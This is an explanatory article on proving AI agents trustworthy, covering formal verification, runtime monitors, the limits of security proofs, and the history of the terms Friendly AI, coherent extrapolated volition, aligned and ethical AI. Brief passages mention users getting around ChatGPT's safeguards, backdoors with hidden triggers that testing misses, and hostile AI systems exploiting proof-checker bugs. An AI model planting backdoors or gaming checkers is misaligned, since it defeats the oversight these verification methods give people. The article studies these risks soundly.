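# Provably trustworthy AI agents and the terms friendly, ethical and trustworthy AI

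## What it means to prove something about an AI agent

Provably trustworthy AI agents are AI systems whose good behaviour is supported by mathematical proof as well as tests. Building them is a research aim that two different groups have pursued. One works in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to check chip designs and critical software. The other worries about very advanced AI, and began asking in the early 2000s whether anyone could prove that a machine would stay "friendly" to humanity. Researchers have also called the desired property ethical, safe, aligned or trustworthy, but these words mean different things. The choice of word matters because a proof establishes only the property that somebody wrote down.

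### Agents, specifications and proofs

An agent is a system that uses what it observes to choose actions toward a goal or task. Its architecture consists of its parts (perception, goals, planning, action) and the connections between them. In many current agents, a large language model makes the plans and ordinary code carries them out. *Agents as Software* (2026) argues for treating an agent like any other program, as an assembly of parts with clear roles that engineers can analyse, test and verify. One advantage of this view is that engineers can sometimes prove something useful about one part without understanding how the rest works.

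Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model covers. In *Trustworthy AI*, the computer scientist Jeannette Wing (2025) asks whether E, M ⊨ P. M is the program or an abstract model of it, E is its environment, and P is the specification, a precise, formal statement of the property the system must have. The symbol ⊨, read "satisfies", stands for the logic and the software used to answer the question. For an agent, E becomes a world model, a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier is the procedure or program that establishes that the agent meets the specification relative to the world model. Some verifiers use model checking, which systematically explores every state the model can reach, while others build a deductive proof. Ideally, the result includes a proof certificate,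 a record of the proof that a small, trusted program can check.

Suppose an agent handles payments. For each request, it sees whether the recipient is approved and whether the amount is under a limit. Its whole program is "pay if the recipient is approved and the amount is under the limit; otherwise hold", and the rule to verify is "pay only approved recipients". The two yes-or-no facts allow four cases.

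| Recipient approved? | Amount under the limit? | Action | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | pay | yes |
| yes | no | hold | yes |
| no | yes | hold | yes |
| no | no | hold | yes |

The rule could fail only in a row where the agent pays an unapproved recipient. There is no such row, and checking this is enough to prove the rule.

Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and". The agent then pays in the top three rows, and in one of them a small sum goes to somebody unapproved. That row is a counterexample, a specific case in which the program breaks the rule, so the programmer knows exactly where to look. A tester who tried only the other three rows would have missed the error.

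The slip also makes the faulty agent pay approved recipients sums over the limit, which the verifier does not report because the rule does not forbid it. An agent that holds every payment would satisfy the rule too, but it would be useless. If a fraudster gets onto the approved list, even the correct program will pay the fraudster, and its proof will still be valid, because the model takes "approved" as given.

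There are soon too many cases to list. Twenty yes-or-no inputs make about a million cases, and three hundred make more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verifiers therefore also reason about many cases at once. The payment program reaches "pay" only when both conditions hold, and whenever both hold the recipient is approved, so every payment goes to an approved recipient. This argument covers any amount of money and any number of recipients, and it would still hold with a hundred more inputs as long as the two conditions still guarded every payment. Some rules, such as "never pay the same invoice twice", are about sequences of actions. To check this one, the model must record which invoices the agent has paid, and the verifier must consider every state that some sequence of requests could produce.

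All this is easy because a person wrote the program and can read it. Wing observes that when a machine-learning model makes the decision, M is machine-generated, unreadable to people and probabilistic, and it computes with real numbers instead of a discrete set of values. Most classical verification tools were developed for programs without these properties.

### What a proof would add to testing

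Testing means running a system on some inputs and observing what it does. It can find faults, but a clean result is weak evidence that none remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, gives the example of ChatGPT, which evaluators examined for months but whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release. Somebody could also plant a backdoor that testers have almost no chance of finding unless they know the trigger. Even a long clean record is only good evidence while conditions stay the same. A million miles without an intervention suggests that a self-driving car fails less than once in a million miles, but that figure no longer applies if human drivers grow more aggressive around such cars, as they may once they get used to them.

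Agents built on language models can also give different results on the same test from one run to the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore suggests pass marks of the form "succeeds on at least 95% of runs". That may be enough for an agent that books restaurants, but it is inadequate for one that moves money. A proof, where one can be obtained, would cover every case in the formal model instead of a sample of runs.

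Researchers also want the assurance to come before deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues would put the burden of evidence on developers once a system passes some threshold of risk, as regulators already do for aircraft and nuclear plants. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, compare their own scheme to drug approval: a potentially harmful AI would have to come with a proof that it met agreed safety standards, and powerful hardware would refuse to run code without one. The comparison is a little awkward, since drug regulators rely on clinical trials, which are tests. In practice the choice is rarely between proof and nothing. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) arranges the options in five levels of rising rigour and cost:

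- simulation, which gives statistical coverage;
- probabilistic model checking, which bounds the chance of failure;
- a runtime monitor, a component outside the agent that checks each proposed action against rules before the agent carries it out;
- model checking up to a fixed bound, which gives a proof within that bound;
- theorem proving, which gives a proof without one.

A company can begin with simulation and move only its most safety-critical properties up the scale.

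Developers update agents constantly, so yesterday's test results may not hold for today's version. A proof about a part that stays fixed can remain valid through these updates. If the two-condition gate controls every payment, its owner can replace the language model behind it and the theorem about payments still holds. Dalrymple and colleagues say more generally that their approach does not depend on how developers produced the core AI system or on whether anyone can interpret it. If the proved part itself changes, the new version needs a new proof. An agent that rewrites its own program also raises the problem of how it could trust its successor's proofs.

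The last hope is for evidence that outsiders can check. Proofs are often very hard to find, but checking one is routine. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a verifier for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The check doesn't depend on who found the proof or why, so a regulator could accept one from a company it distrusts, or from an AI system that nobody trusts. Proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s, is based on this idea. A program arrives with a proof of its own compliance, and the receiving machine checks the proof before running the program. The labour of writing such proofs used to be a strong objection, but case studies in Bernstein's *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025) suggest that it is now often manageable for people writing mathematical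 papers. An outsider still has to read the specification. The checker confirms that the proof establishes a given statement, but only a person can judge whether that was the right statement to prove.

### What "provably" does not mean

The word "prove" is easy to misunderstand. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* to prevent such misunderstanding. The essay draws its lesson from cryptography, where sellers sometimes advertise encryption as "provably secure".

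The model case is an encryption system that Michael Rabin devised in 1979. Its public key is a large number n, the product of two secret primes. In the simplest version, the sender squares the message and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. The receiver, who knows the primes, can undo the squaring. Rabin proved that anybody else who could undo it efficiently could also factor n. Suppose an attacker has a method for finding these square roots. The attacker picks a number r, squares it, and applies the method to the remainder. Such a remainder normally has four square roots, so the answer, s, has an even chance of being neither r nor −r. If it is neither, n divides (r − s)(r + s) without dividing either factor, and the greatest common divisor of r − s and n is one of the secret primes. For example, with n = 77 and r = 10, the remainder is 23. Another root of 23 is 45, and 45 − 10 = 35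 shares the factor 7 with 77.

So breaking the cipher is at least as hard as factoring. Neither Rabin nor the many cryptographers who have since relied on the assumption proved that factoring is hard. Dai (2005) noted in *mathematical reasoning*, a post to a mailing list, that nobody had invented a cipher that was provably hard to break by computation. Such a proof would require at least that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. The factoring assumption is supported by experience. In September 2026 Scientific American reported that a researcher named Lu had factored RSA-260, the largest RSA challenge number factored up to that time, though far smaller than the numbers in practical use. Such records help users decide how large n should be, but they cannot rule out a much faster method.

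An assumption can also become less credible while every proof that uses it remains valid. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the algorithm beats older methods only at key sizes far larger than those in use, and Anthropic still ranks both standards among the strongest available. But Anthropic lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the family of problems both standards rely on. An independent review group called the scale of the attack "galactic" but expected improvements soon, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption*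 (2026) notes that Anthropic also published machine-checked proofs of the results, so checkable proofs reduced confidence in an assumption that other security proofs depend on.

MIRI's next complaint is that formal requirements can leave out an attack. Soon after Rabin's paper, Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, pointed out that an attacker might trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's own argument explains why this is so damaging. The attacker squares r and sends the result to the user, who decrypts it with the method the attacker was supposed to lack. The s that comes back gives the attacker an even chance of factoring n. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA encryption by studying the error messages that followed failed attacks. Other attackers measure the power a computer draws or the radiation it gives off while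 it decrypts, and security proofs usually don't account for either.

Verified software has the same weak point. The project behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that reaches down to its binary code, advises users to understand the proof's assumptions because faults can still occur there. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumption that devices that can write directly to memory are either absent or well behaved. A misbehaving device could overwrite the kernel.

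A programmer's experiment from April 2026 gives a fair idea of what verification achieved in one case. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a data-compression library, with machine-generated inputs. The proofs were written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The application code produced no memory errors across 105 million runs, according to figures quoted by jmason.ie (2026) under the same title. The experiment also found two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One involved a property that nobody had specified, and the other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the proofs assume is correct.

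The model can also be wrong about the program itself. *Specula* (2026) reports that when AI systems write formal models of existing software, the models often omit important behaviours and allow states that the software never reaches. Readers may therefore learn very little about the software from a correct proof about such a model.

Finally, published proofs contain mistakes. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues presented a digital signature scheme called OMS with a proof of its security. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that an attacker could easily break it. The error had gone undetected even though the proof was only four pages long. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects such cases and concludes, from anecdotal evidence, that flawed proofs are common but false theorems are much rarer. The mathematician Ralph Boas, who edited a reviewing journal, reportedly thought that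 most new results were true but perhaps half of their proofs were wrong. The rarity of false theorems is less reassuring in security than in pure mathematics, because attackers look for the exceptions.

Machine checking removes most human slips, but it makes the result depend on the checker being correct. In July 2026 somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) records that both Lean's kernel, the core that checks proofs, and an independent checker accepted it; three days later a programmer traced the result to a kernel bug. In September Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a Lean bug, since patched, that let a very short bogus proof of that theorem pass as checked. Honest mathematicians are unlikely to stumble on such tricks, but Tegmark and Omohundro want to accept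 proofs from AI systems that may be hostile and might exploit such bugs deliberately.

MIRI applies these doubts to friendliness. Nobody can be completely certain that a formal definition of "friendliness" captures everything people care about, or that the reasoning built on it is free of error, so no general AI could be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense. MIRI considers the definition the bigger problem, because writing it takes a lot of philosophy and humans have a poor record at philosophy. MIRI still wanted proofs, to complement testing and add confidence. Its slogan was that an AI proved correct might work, while one without a proof definitely would not. The essay supports the first claim well, but the second is a conviction about self-improving AI that the comparison with cryptography doesn't establish. MIRI also didn't expect anyone to verify a whole AI system, and thought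 proofs might cover only the top layer of control.

In a September 2005 mailing-list message that the essay reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI researcher who introduced the term Friendly AI, had given a more exact reason for wanting proofs. He argued that if the axioms are consistent, a valid proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. He did not claim certainty, since the axioms themselves might be inconsistent. If informal judgements are each right 99.9% of the time, ten in a row will all be right about 99% of the time, but ten thousand in a row only about once in 22,000 attempts. An AI that relied on informal judgement each time it rewrote itself would therefore be very likely to make a mistake eventually, if it rewrote itself enough times. Yudkowsky hoped that it could instead prove its rewrites correct,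 much as engineers prove processor designs correct by choosing the intermediate steps and letting a machine verify them.

His argument is about the proof, however, and errors about the world still accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If an agent is proven to behave safely in that model for n steps, the probability that it will do so in reality is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is ten thousand, that minimum is again about one in 22,000.

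## What "friendly AI" has meant

MIRI thought that defining friendliness was a bigger problem than reasoning about it, and by 2013 its researchers had been working on the definition for twelve years. They began with a simple definition in *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction from MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. It defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity", and gives the killer machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples of the opposite. Over the next decade the term gained several other meanings, and an AI that fits one can easily fail to fit another.

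### Creating Friendly AI

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a much longer treatment that followed in June, used the term for "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Yudkowsky thought such systems might quickly improve themselves far past the human level, so he ruled out any method that relied on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed. "Friendly" described the systems' external behaviour, roughly what a human would call friendly, and did not specify their internal design.

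Yudkowsky expected twenty futurists to give twenty answers about how a Friendly AI should behave, but he thought that some of their disagreement was about facts. He imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, though both want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would work out which side was safer and send the cars there, so nobody would have to settle the dispute in advance.

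Some moral disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts. In a section called "The Actual Definition of Friendliness", Yudkowsky divides each person into three layers: the mental equipment practically all humans share, the abilities in which they differ by degree, and a personal layer of beliefs and memories. The AI starts with its programmers' ways of choosing between moral beliefs and revises them until nothing depends on the programmers' personal layer. To find what would be left, he imagines combining everyone's preferences. Selfish wishes nearly cancel out because each person's wishes favour somebody different, while altruistic wishes point the same way and add up. If one child wants a whole candy bar and another wants to split it evenly, the fair result is an even split, not a compromise that gives the first child three-quarters.

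Wishes that favour one person cancel out, but this works less well for a wish that half of humanity shares at the expense of the other half. Where wishes fail to converge, Yudkowsky falls back on a majority vote. He also asked only for sufficient convergence, meaning that the AI's judgements had to be at least as settled as existing human intuitions (he guessed that 95% of people would object to exterminating humanity to solve a mathematical problem) and that no individual should have much to gain from whatever stayed open.

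By this stage "Friendly" meant more than good behaviour. An AI that benefited people for centuries without working out what humans have in common would be Friendly by the book's opening definition but not by its "actual" one.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) replaced that part of the theory in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his running example, a man named Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he wrongly guesses box A and asks for it. Someone who knew the diamond was in box B but gave him box A would be doing what Fred asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B.

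Under this proposal, a Friendly AI would start by acting on humankind's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky defined CEV in what he called poetic terms, then explained each phrase. It is what people would wish for if they "knew more", "thought faster", were "more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". Thinking faster includes thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler method after another week's thought. The third condition deals with desires that people disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at the plan, so his volition does not include it. The last condition accounts for the fact that people change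 one another's minds and don't make every decision alone.

The rest of the definition covers how to combine billions of people's volitions. The AI acts where they agree and leaves options open where the future depends on decisions humanity hasn't made yet. Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might offset a weak, confused one of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be more willing to prevent things than to bring them about. If our unimaginably distant selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

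Yudkowsky argues against the simpler approach of giving the AI a list of good principles, because the AI would give no weight to any value the list left out. He illustrates this by treating what people value as a sum U₁ + U₂ + … + U₂₄₅, with one term for each human drive, though he grants that minds do not really work this way. Suppose programmers copy ten of the terms, slightly wrongly, as V₁ to V₁₀, where V₁ is safety, and leave out U₁₁, which is liberty. The AI would then count a measure that adds one unit of safety and removes a hundred units of liberty as a gain of one, while the people living under it would lose ninety-nine. Extrapolation was supposed to include all the terms by working from human minds rather than from a programmer's summary of them.

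Yudkowsky meant CEV only as an "initial dynamic", a process good enough to work out what process humanity would prefer. If humanity would want no such AI, the system should shut itself down. If human volition proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt had to "fail visibly and safely". He had limited confidence in the details. According to a note in the essay, it was out of date after two days, and he said he might abandon the whole idea in 2005.

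To prove that an AI implements CEV, a verifier would need a precise statement of the extrapolation process, and the essay does not supply one. Yudkowsky describes the step between Fred's brain and Fred's volition as "something complicated", and warns that calling a process volition-extrapolating does not make it so. One could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves and still call the process volition-extrapolating.

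The conditional form of the definition also causes trouble. *Towards Friendly AI* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an objection from the philosophers Boyles and Joaquin about reasoning from "if" clauses that are contrary to fact. "We could play outside if the weather were good" sounds true, but it also requires the playing field to be open. "What we would want if we knew more" also depends on unstated conditions, and the list of them has no obvious end.

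### The capital F

Yudkowsky later wrote a shorter introduction and asked, in a mailing-list message, that links to *Creating Friendly AI* be redirected to it. It was published as a book chapter, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). The chapter uses "Friendly AI" to mean both "a body of technique", the knowledge of how to give a powerful AI a chosen target, and the product of that technique, "an AI created with specified motivations".

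He capitalised the F in both senses to exclude the intuitive meaning of "friendly". He had already drawn this distinction in 2001, when he wrote that Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat, had nothing in it to make it "friendly, much less Friendly". *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, adds that a Friendly AI need not be personable, fun to be with or even sentient.

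### Four definitions and a chemistry machine

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, remarked that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible". A LessWrong post from that year, *Work harder on tabooing “Friendly AI”*, asks what he could have meant. (On LessWrong, to taboo a word is to spell out its meaning instead of using it.) He surely did not mean that the idea of an AI that does more good than harm was incoherent.

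The post's author collected other definitions. In a paper on "Oracle AI" (AI that only answers questions), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom defined friendly AI as "AI systems designed to be of low risk". Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon defined it as "an AI with a stable, desirable utility function" (a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent prefers them). In places, writers seemed to mean an AI that follows an ideal extrapolation of human values, as in CEV. The author also considered "provably friendly", but that describes the evidence that an AI is friendly, not what friendliness consists of.

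A simple machine shows how the four differ. It answers questions about chemistry and can only print text. Its designers gave it no internet access and no skills outside chemistry. For each question, it prints the answer its library makes most probable. Only hospitals use it, and they save many lives with it.

| A Friendly AI is one that... | Source | Does the machine qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| benefits humans on the whole | *What is Friendly AI?* | yes, in the hands of hospitals |
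| has a low-risk design | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom | yes |
| has a stable, desirable utility function | Muehlhauser and Salamon | no, on the ordinary reading |
| follows an ideal extrapolation of human values | the CEV proposal | no |

The first verdict depends on who the customers are. If poisoners bought the machine, it would stop being Friendly without any change to its program. The second verdict depends on what the designers did, so it would still hold after an unlucky accident.

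Commenters on the post disagreed about cases like the third. One held that any computable agent can be described as maximising utility, by giving a score of 1 to whatever a model of the agent is about to do and 0 to everything else. Another replied that a score attached after the choice plays no part in making it. If the designers did give the machine a real utility function that rewarded accurate answers and never changed, it might pass the third test. It would still fail the fourth, because it has no information about what anyone would want on reflection and would tell Fred how to poison Steve.

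LessWrong's wiki entry classifies a safe question-answerer as neither Friendly nor Unfriendly, partly because its effects may depend on its operators. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky mocks the idea that a superintelligent question-answerer would be safe merely because it only answers questions. He argues that a superintelligence will search for ways to reach its goals that its designers never considered.

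### Sliding between the senses

*Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* raises the concern that switching between broad and narrow definitions could take the place of an argument. Nearly everyone agrees that advanced AI should be beneficial, which is the broad sense of "Friendly". If the word then comes to mean "having a utility function that extrapolates human values", the same people appear to have endorsed a particular research programme, though they have been given no reason to think that other designs could not be beneficial.

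The Oracle AI paper, for example, argued that if somebody could design a friendly Oracle AI, somebody could most likely design a friendly AI without the restriction, making the restriction unnecessary. This does not follow if "friendly" means "low-risk", since the restriction may be the only thing keeping the risk low, as it is with the chemistry machine. The argument makes more sense if "friendly" means having a safe utility function, because a motive that keeps an AI in its box might also make it safe outside. One of the paper's authors replied that they had meant utility-based designs all along, and apologised if this was unclear. He had written "low risk" because he thought that surviving superintelligence was the hard part and that the nice things would be easy to add afterwards. The inference works with the meaning he gave, but he was also conceding that the paper's printed definition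 was not the one intended.

Muehlhauser and the post's author had a similar exchange about "Nanny AI", AI researcher Ben Goertzel's idea for an AI that would watch over humanity and protect it from dangers. The author had noticed that Muehlhauser and Salamon seemed to exclude Nanny AI from Friendly AI, although nothing in their definition did. Muehlhauser answered that Nanny AI might be "FAI-complete", meaning that its builders might have to solve every problem of Friendly AI, so that it would really *be* Friendly AI. The author replied that even if building Nanny AI required solving all those problems, the result would not necessarily be Friendly AI.

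A better answer came from a commenter who split the subject into separate questions: whether creating an AI would have good consequences, whether the AI has a utility function, how to define humanity's utility function, how closely the two match, and whether the AI's is stable. The Singularity Institute's position can then be stated as the thesis that an AI will have good consequences *only if* its utility function is stable and matches a careful definition of humanity's extremely closely. This thesis avoids equivocation, but it needs a defence. It is false of the chemistry machine but may be true of a superintelligence, and the disagreement about superintelligence is substantive.

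One reader suspected that the term existed to win people's agreement before they asked what it meant. Someone replied that Friendly AI is like quicksort, a sorting algorithm. Knowing exactly what quicksort is means knowing how to write it, and by the same reasoning, anyone who knew exactly what Friendly AI meant would already have the source code. Other commenters pointed out that "Friendly AI" names what people want from an algorithm, which they can state without knowing the algorithm. For example, "the same items, in ascending order" fully specifies sorting without mentioning a method. People can even specify something no program could do, such as tell whether any given program will ever stop. Anyone who hopes to prove something about a Friendly AI therefore needs to say precisely what one is, even without knowing how to build it.

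### Goertzel's and Waser's objections

Goertzel had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, in its opening pages, as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. By 2006 he thought Friendly AI was very likely unachievable "for basic conceptual reasons", though not morally bad to pursue. He preferred to guide the long-term development of AI with abstract aims such as compassion, growth and choice. In a later statement quoted in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, he was unconvinced that "provably safe" general AI was feasible, found the goal of friendliness nebulous, and expected that useful systems would need some fundamental unpredictability. He wanted to learn about the ethics of such systems by studying early versions.

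A system can have provable guarantees even if part of it is unpredictable. The payment gate described earlier keeps its guarantee however erratic the language model behind it is. The vagueness of the goal is a more serious objection, and MIRI conceded much of it in its 2013 essay. But the objection applies mainly to the narrow senses of "friendly AI", because people can often recognise that a machine does more good than harm without a formula for "good".

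Goertzel's own aims are no easier to define. He had also dismissed the argument that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly, since nobody proposes to build a random mind. *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, a draft written in response to him, argues that the danger remains even for people who choose their design carefully, because an AI will have trouble acquiring human concepts such as "compassion". Language models now use that word fluently, which weakens the argument somewhat, although a system can use a word well without being guided by its meaning.

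Mark Waser criticized Friendly AI more harshly in 2011, charging that it staked humanity's future on one untested approach, was driven by fear, divided the universe into "us" and "them", and rejected diversity. It also relied on calculating CEV with an algorithm nobody had discovered. His alternative, Rational Universal Benevolence, drew on game theory and evolutionary ethics. *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* argues that an agent should be ethical and improve its community because it will then get help and avoid interference, and that a rational community should punish members who do neither. Waser concluded that cooperation is stable but slavery is not.

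He was right about the missing algorithm. The charge of dividing "us" from "them" fits CEV less well, since Yudkowsky gave the programmers no more say than anyone else, though CEV starts from human wishes alone. *Relitigating the race to build Friendly AI*, a LessWrong debate from late 2025, includes a blunt defence against the single-basket objection, which is that building a Friendly AI to reduce the risk of extinction was a very bad plan, but its supporters thought every other plan was worse. Answering that defence requires comparing the plan with its alternatives, not just listing its faults.

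Waser's alternative also has a weakness, because a superintelligence might not need its neighbours and so might not care about their help or punishment. He nevertheless claimed that his goals, built into a design like Yudkowsky's, would produce a Friendly AI, so he kept the term for the result while rejecting the proposed way of achieving it.

### From "friendly" to "aligned"

MIRI changed "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" in drafts of its research agenda between 23 October and 20 November 2014, according to a comment on *When was the term AI alignment coined*. The commenter, writing on MIRI's behalf, recalled that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested the word. When asked later, Russell said he had not coined the name. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces it to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in an essay Russell published in November 2014. MIRI dropped "value"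 so that people would not mistake the problem of teaching an AI what to value for the whole problem. Yudkowsky adopted the new term in 2015 and the researcher Paul Christiano in 2016, and a newsletter and an online forum made it standard in 2018.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's published agenda, defines an AI system more intelligent than people as aligned with human interests if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". A footnote suggests that "sentient beings" would be more careful than "human", because Soares and Fallenstein would not want to benefit people at the expense of animals or any sentient machines.

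Unlike the 2001 definition, which was about actions, this one is about goals, so it excludes the chemistry machine, which has essentially no goals. It also separates making an agent reliably pursue *some* goal from specifying a good one. Designers might manage the first before anybody knows how to do the second, and Soares and Fallenstein thought the first offered more problems that researchers could already tackle.

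The meaning of "aligned" soon loosened too. By July 2016 another MIRI agenda used it as shorthand for aligned with the interests of the operators, who may want things that are bad for everyone else. Christiano used it more narrowly for an AI that tries to do what its operator wants. MIRI's plans had also changed. A participant in the 2025 debate believed that around 2016 it stopped aiming for an AI that would carry out humanity's CEV on its own authority and turned to a limited, correctable one that could make the world safe enough for others to solve full Friendliness later.

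In the wiki entry *Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky calls the phrase "an old term" for an advanced AI successfully aligned with "some idealized version of humane values", such as extrapolated volition. He adds that the term mildly suggests an AI acting on its own authority, since that was the scenario he first had in mind. He defines an UnFriendly AI as one that specifically does not target humane objectives, like a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Some things are neither, including a rock and a genie that considers only short-term objectives.

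On LessWrong the term now appears mostly in arguments about the past, and in the 2025 debate it refers chiefly to what MIRI once planned to build. Elsewhere some writers still use it for current work. Sun and colleagues, in their December 2024 review, collect definitions that range from AI that behaves like a person's friend to AI that at least does no harm, and they find most of them one-sided. They define Friendly AI as systems that put human safety and well-being first and also foster "mutual respect, understanding, and trust" between humans and AI. They apply the term to work on explaining AI decisions, protecting privacy, reducing bias and responding to users' emotions, which concerns systems far less advanced than the self-improving planners envisioned in 2001. They also say Friendly AI should attend to people's emotional needs, which is close to the everyday sense of "friendly" that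 Yudkowsky capitalized the word to exclude.

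## Ethical, trustworthy and safe AI, and how they differ from friendly AI

People who work on privacy, bias or the explanation of AI decisions usually call their subject ethical, trustworthy or safe AI, and rarely Friendly AI. The first three terms come from moral philosophy, government policy and engineering. They apply even to systems far simpler than a self-improving planner. For example, people may ask whether a cash machine is safe or a credit-scoring program is trustworthy, but hardly anyone would ask whether either is Friendly.

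### Two senses of "ethical AI"

"Ethical AI" can mean a machine that applies moral rules, or AI that people develop and use ethically. Either can exist without the other. A company could build a chess program ethically, with data it had permission to use, and the program would apply no moral rules. Another company could use stolen private letters to train a program that reasons well about moral dilemmas.

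For machines that apply moral rules, the usual starting point is a classification that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, restated its four kinds of ethical agent:

- An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects, whether or not anybody intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
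- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, in its design. A cash machine checks the customer's balance, pays out the right amount and limits daily withdrawals.
- An explicit ethical agent can pick out the ethically relevant facts in many situations, apply general principles to them and find a reasonable answer when the principles conflict.
- A full ethical agent makes such judgements and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

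Each kind of good agent can have a bad counterpart. A computer is an implicit unethical agent if a virus has set it up to send spam. Moor also imagines a program that compares dates using only the last two digits of the year. The program served people well until 2000 and misled them afterwards, though nobody had changed its code. Similarly, whether the chemistry machine was friendly depended on its customers.

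The payment gate described earlier is an implicit ethical agent. Its proof needed no theory of ethics because the programmer had already decided what the gate must never do. An explicit ethical agent is harder to verify because the verifier must also check how it weighs principles against each other. This is feasible when programmers have written down and ranked the principles, as researchers did for an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft. Moor thought that a machine might instead acquire its ethics through neural network training or simulated evolution, in which case there may be no written ranking to check.

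Moor proposed testing explicit agents by comparing a robot's decisions with human ones or by asking the robot to justify them. He preferred justifications because people often disagree about the right decision. If a robot's justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, he would accept the robot as competent in that area. This test looks weaker now than it did in 2007, since a language model can write a persuasive justification for a decision regardless of what produced the decision.

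In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor also distinguished whether a robot can make a decision well from whether it should be allowed to make it. A robot might choose somebody's next meal better than she would, but she could still reasonably want to choose it herself. But after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, when people badly mismanaged the relief effort, a robot might distribute aid more competently and fairly. Moor considered robots' lack of common sense probably the most serious objection to building ethical robots, though language models have since supplied a good deal of it.

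A machine can apply moral rules without being beneficial. Moor's example is a robot assistant that must never let a human come to harm through inaction, as in Isaac Asimov's stories. The robot would be an explicit ethical agent, but it might interfere with many of its owner's plans, because most human plans involve some risk.

Some philosophers would not call Moor's weaker cases agents. *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) reserves the word for full ethical agents. Calling the digital watch an agent is a stretch, since it doesn't choose actions toward a goal. But the payment agent chooses between paying and holding, and a verifier can examine those choices without first settling whether the agent is conscious.

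In the late 2010s, companies and governments began to publish large numbers of principles for ethical conduct by AI developers. In 2018 Google pledged to build AI that was socially beneficial, avoided unfair bias and was accountable to people, and it listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons. Microsoft's principles were fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a similar set in 2019. The European Commission's expert group chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability as its principles for developing, deploying and using AI (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination*, 2019).

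These lists resemble one another partly because they are so general. A company can also withdraw its principles, as Google did in February 2025 when it dropped the list of uses it would not pursue. Evidence of ethical conduct therefore has to come from what the company does, such as how it collected its data and whom it sells to, rather than from a proof about the program.

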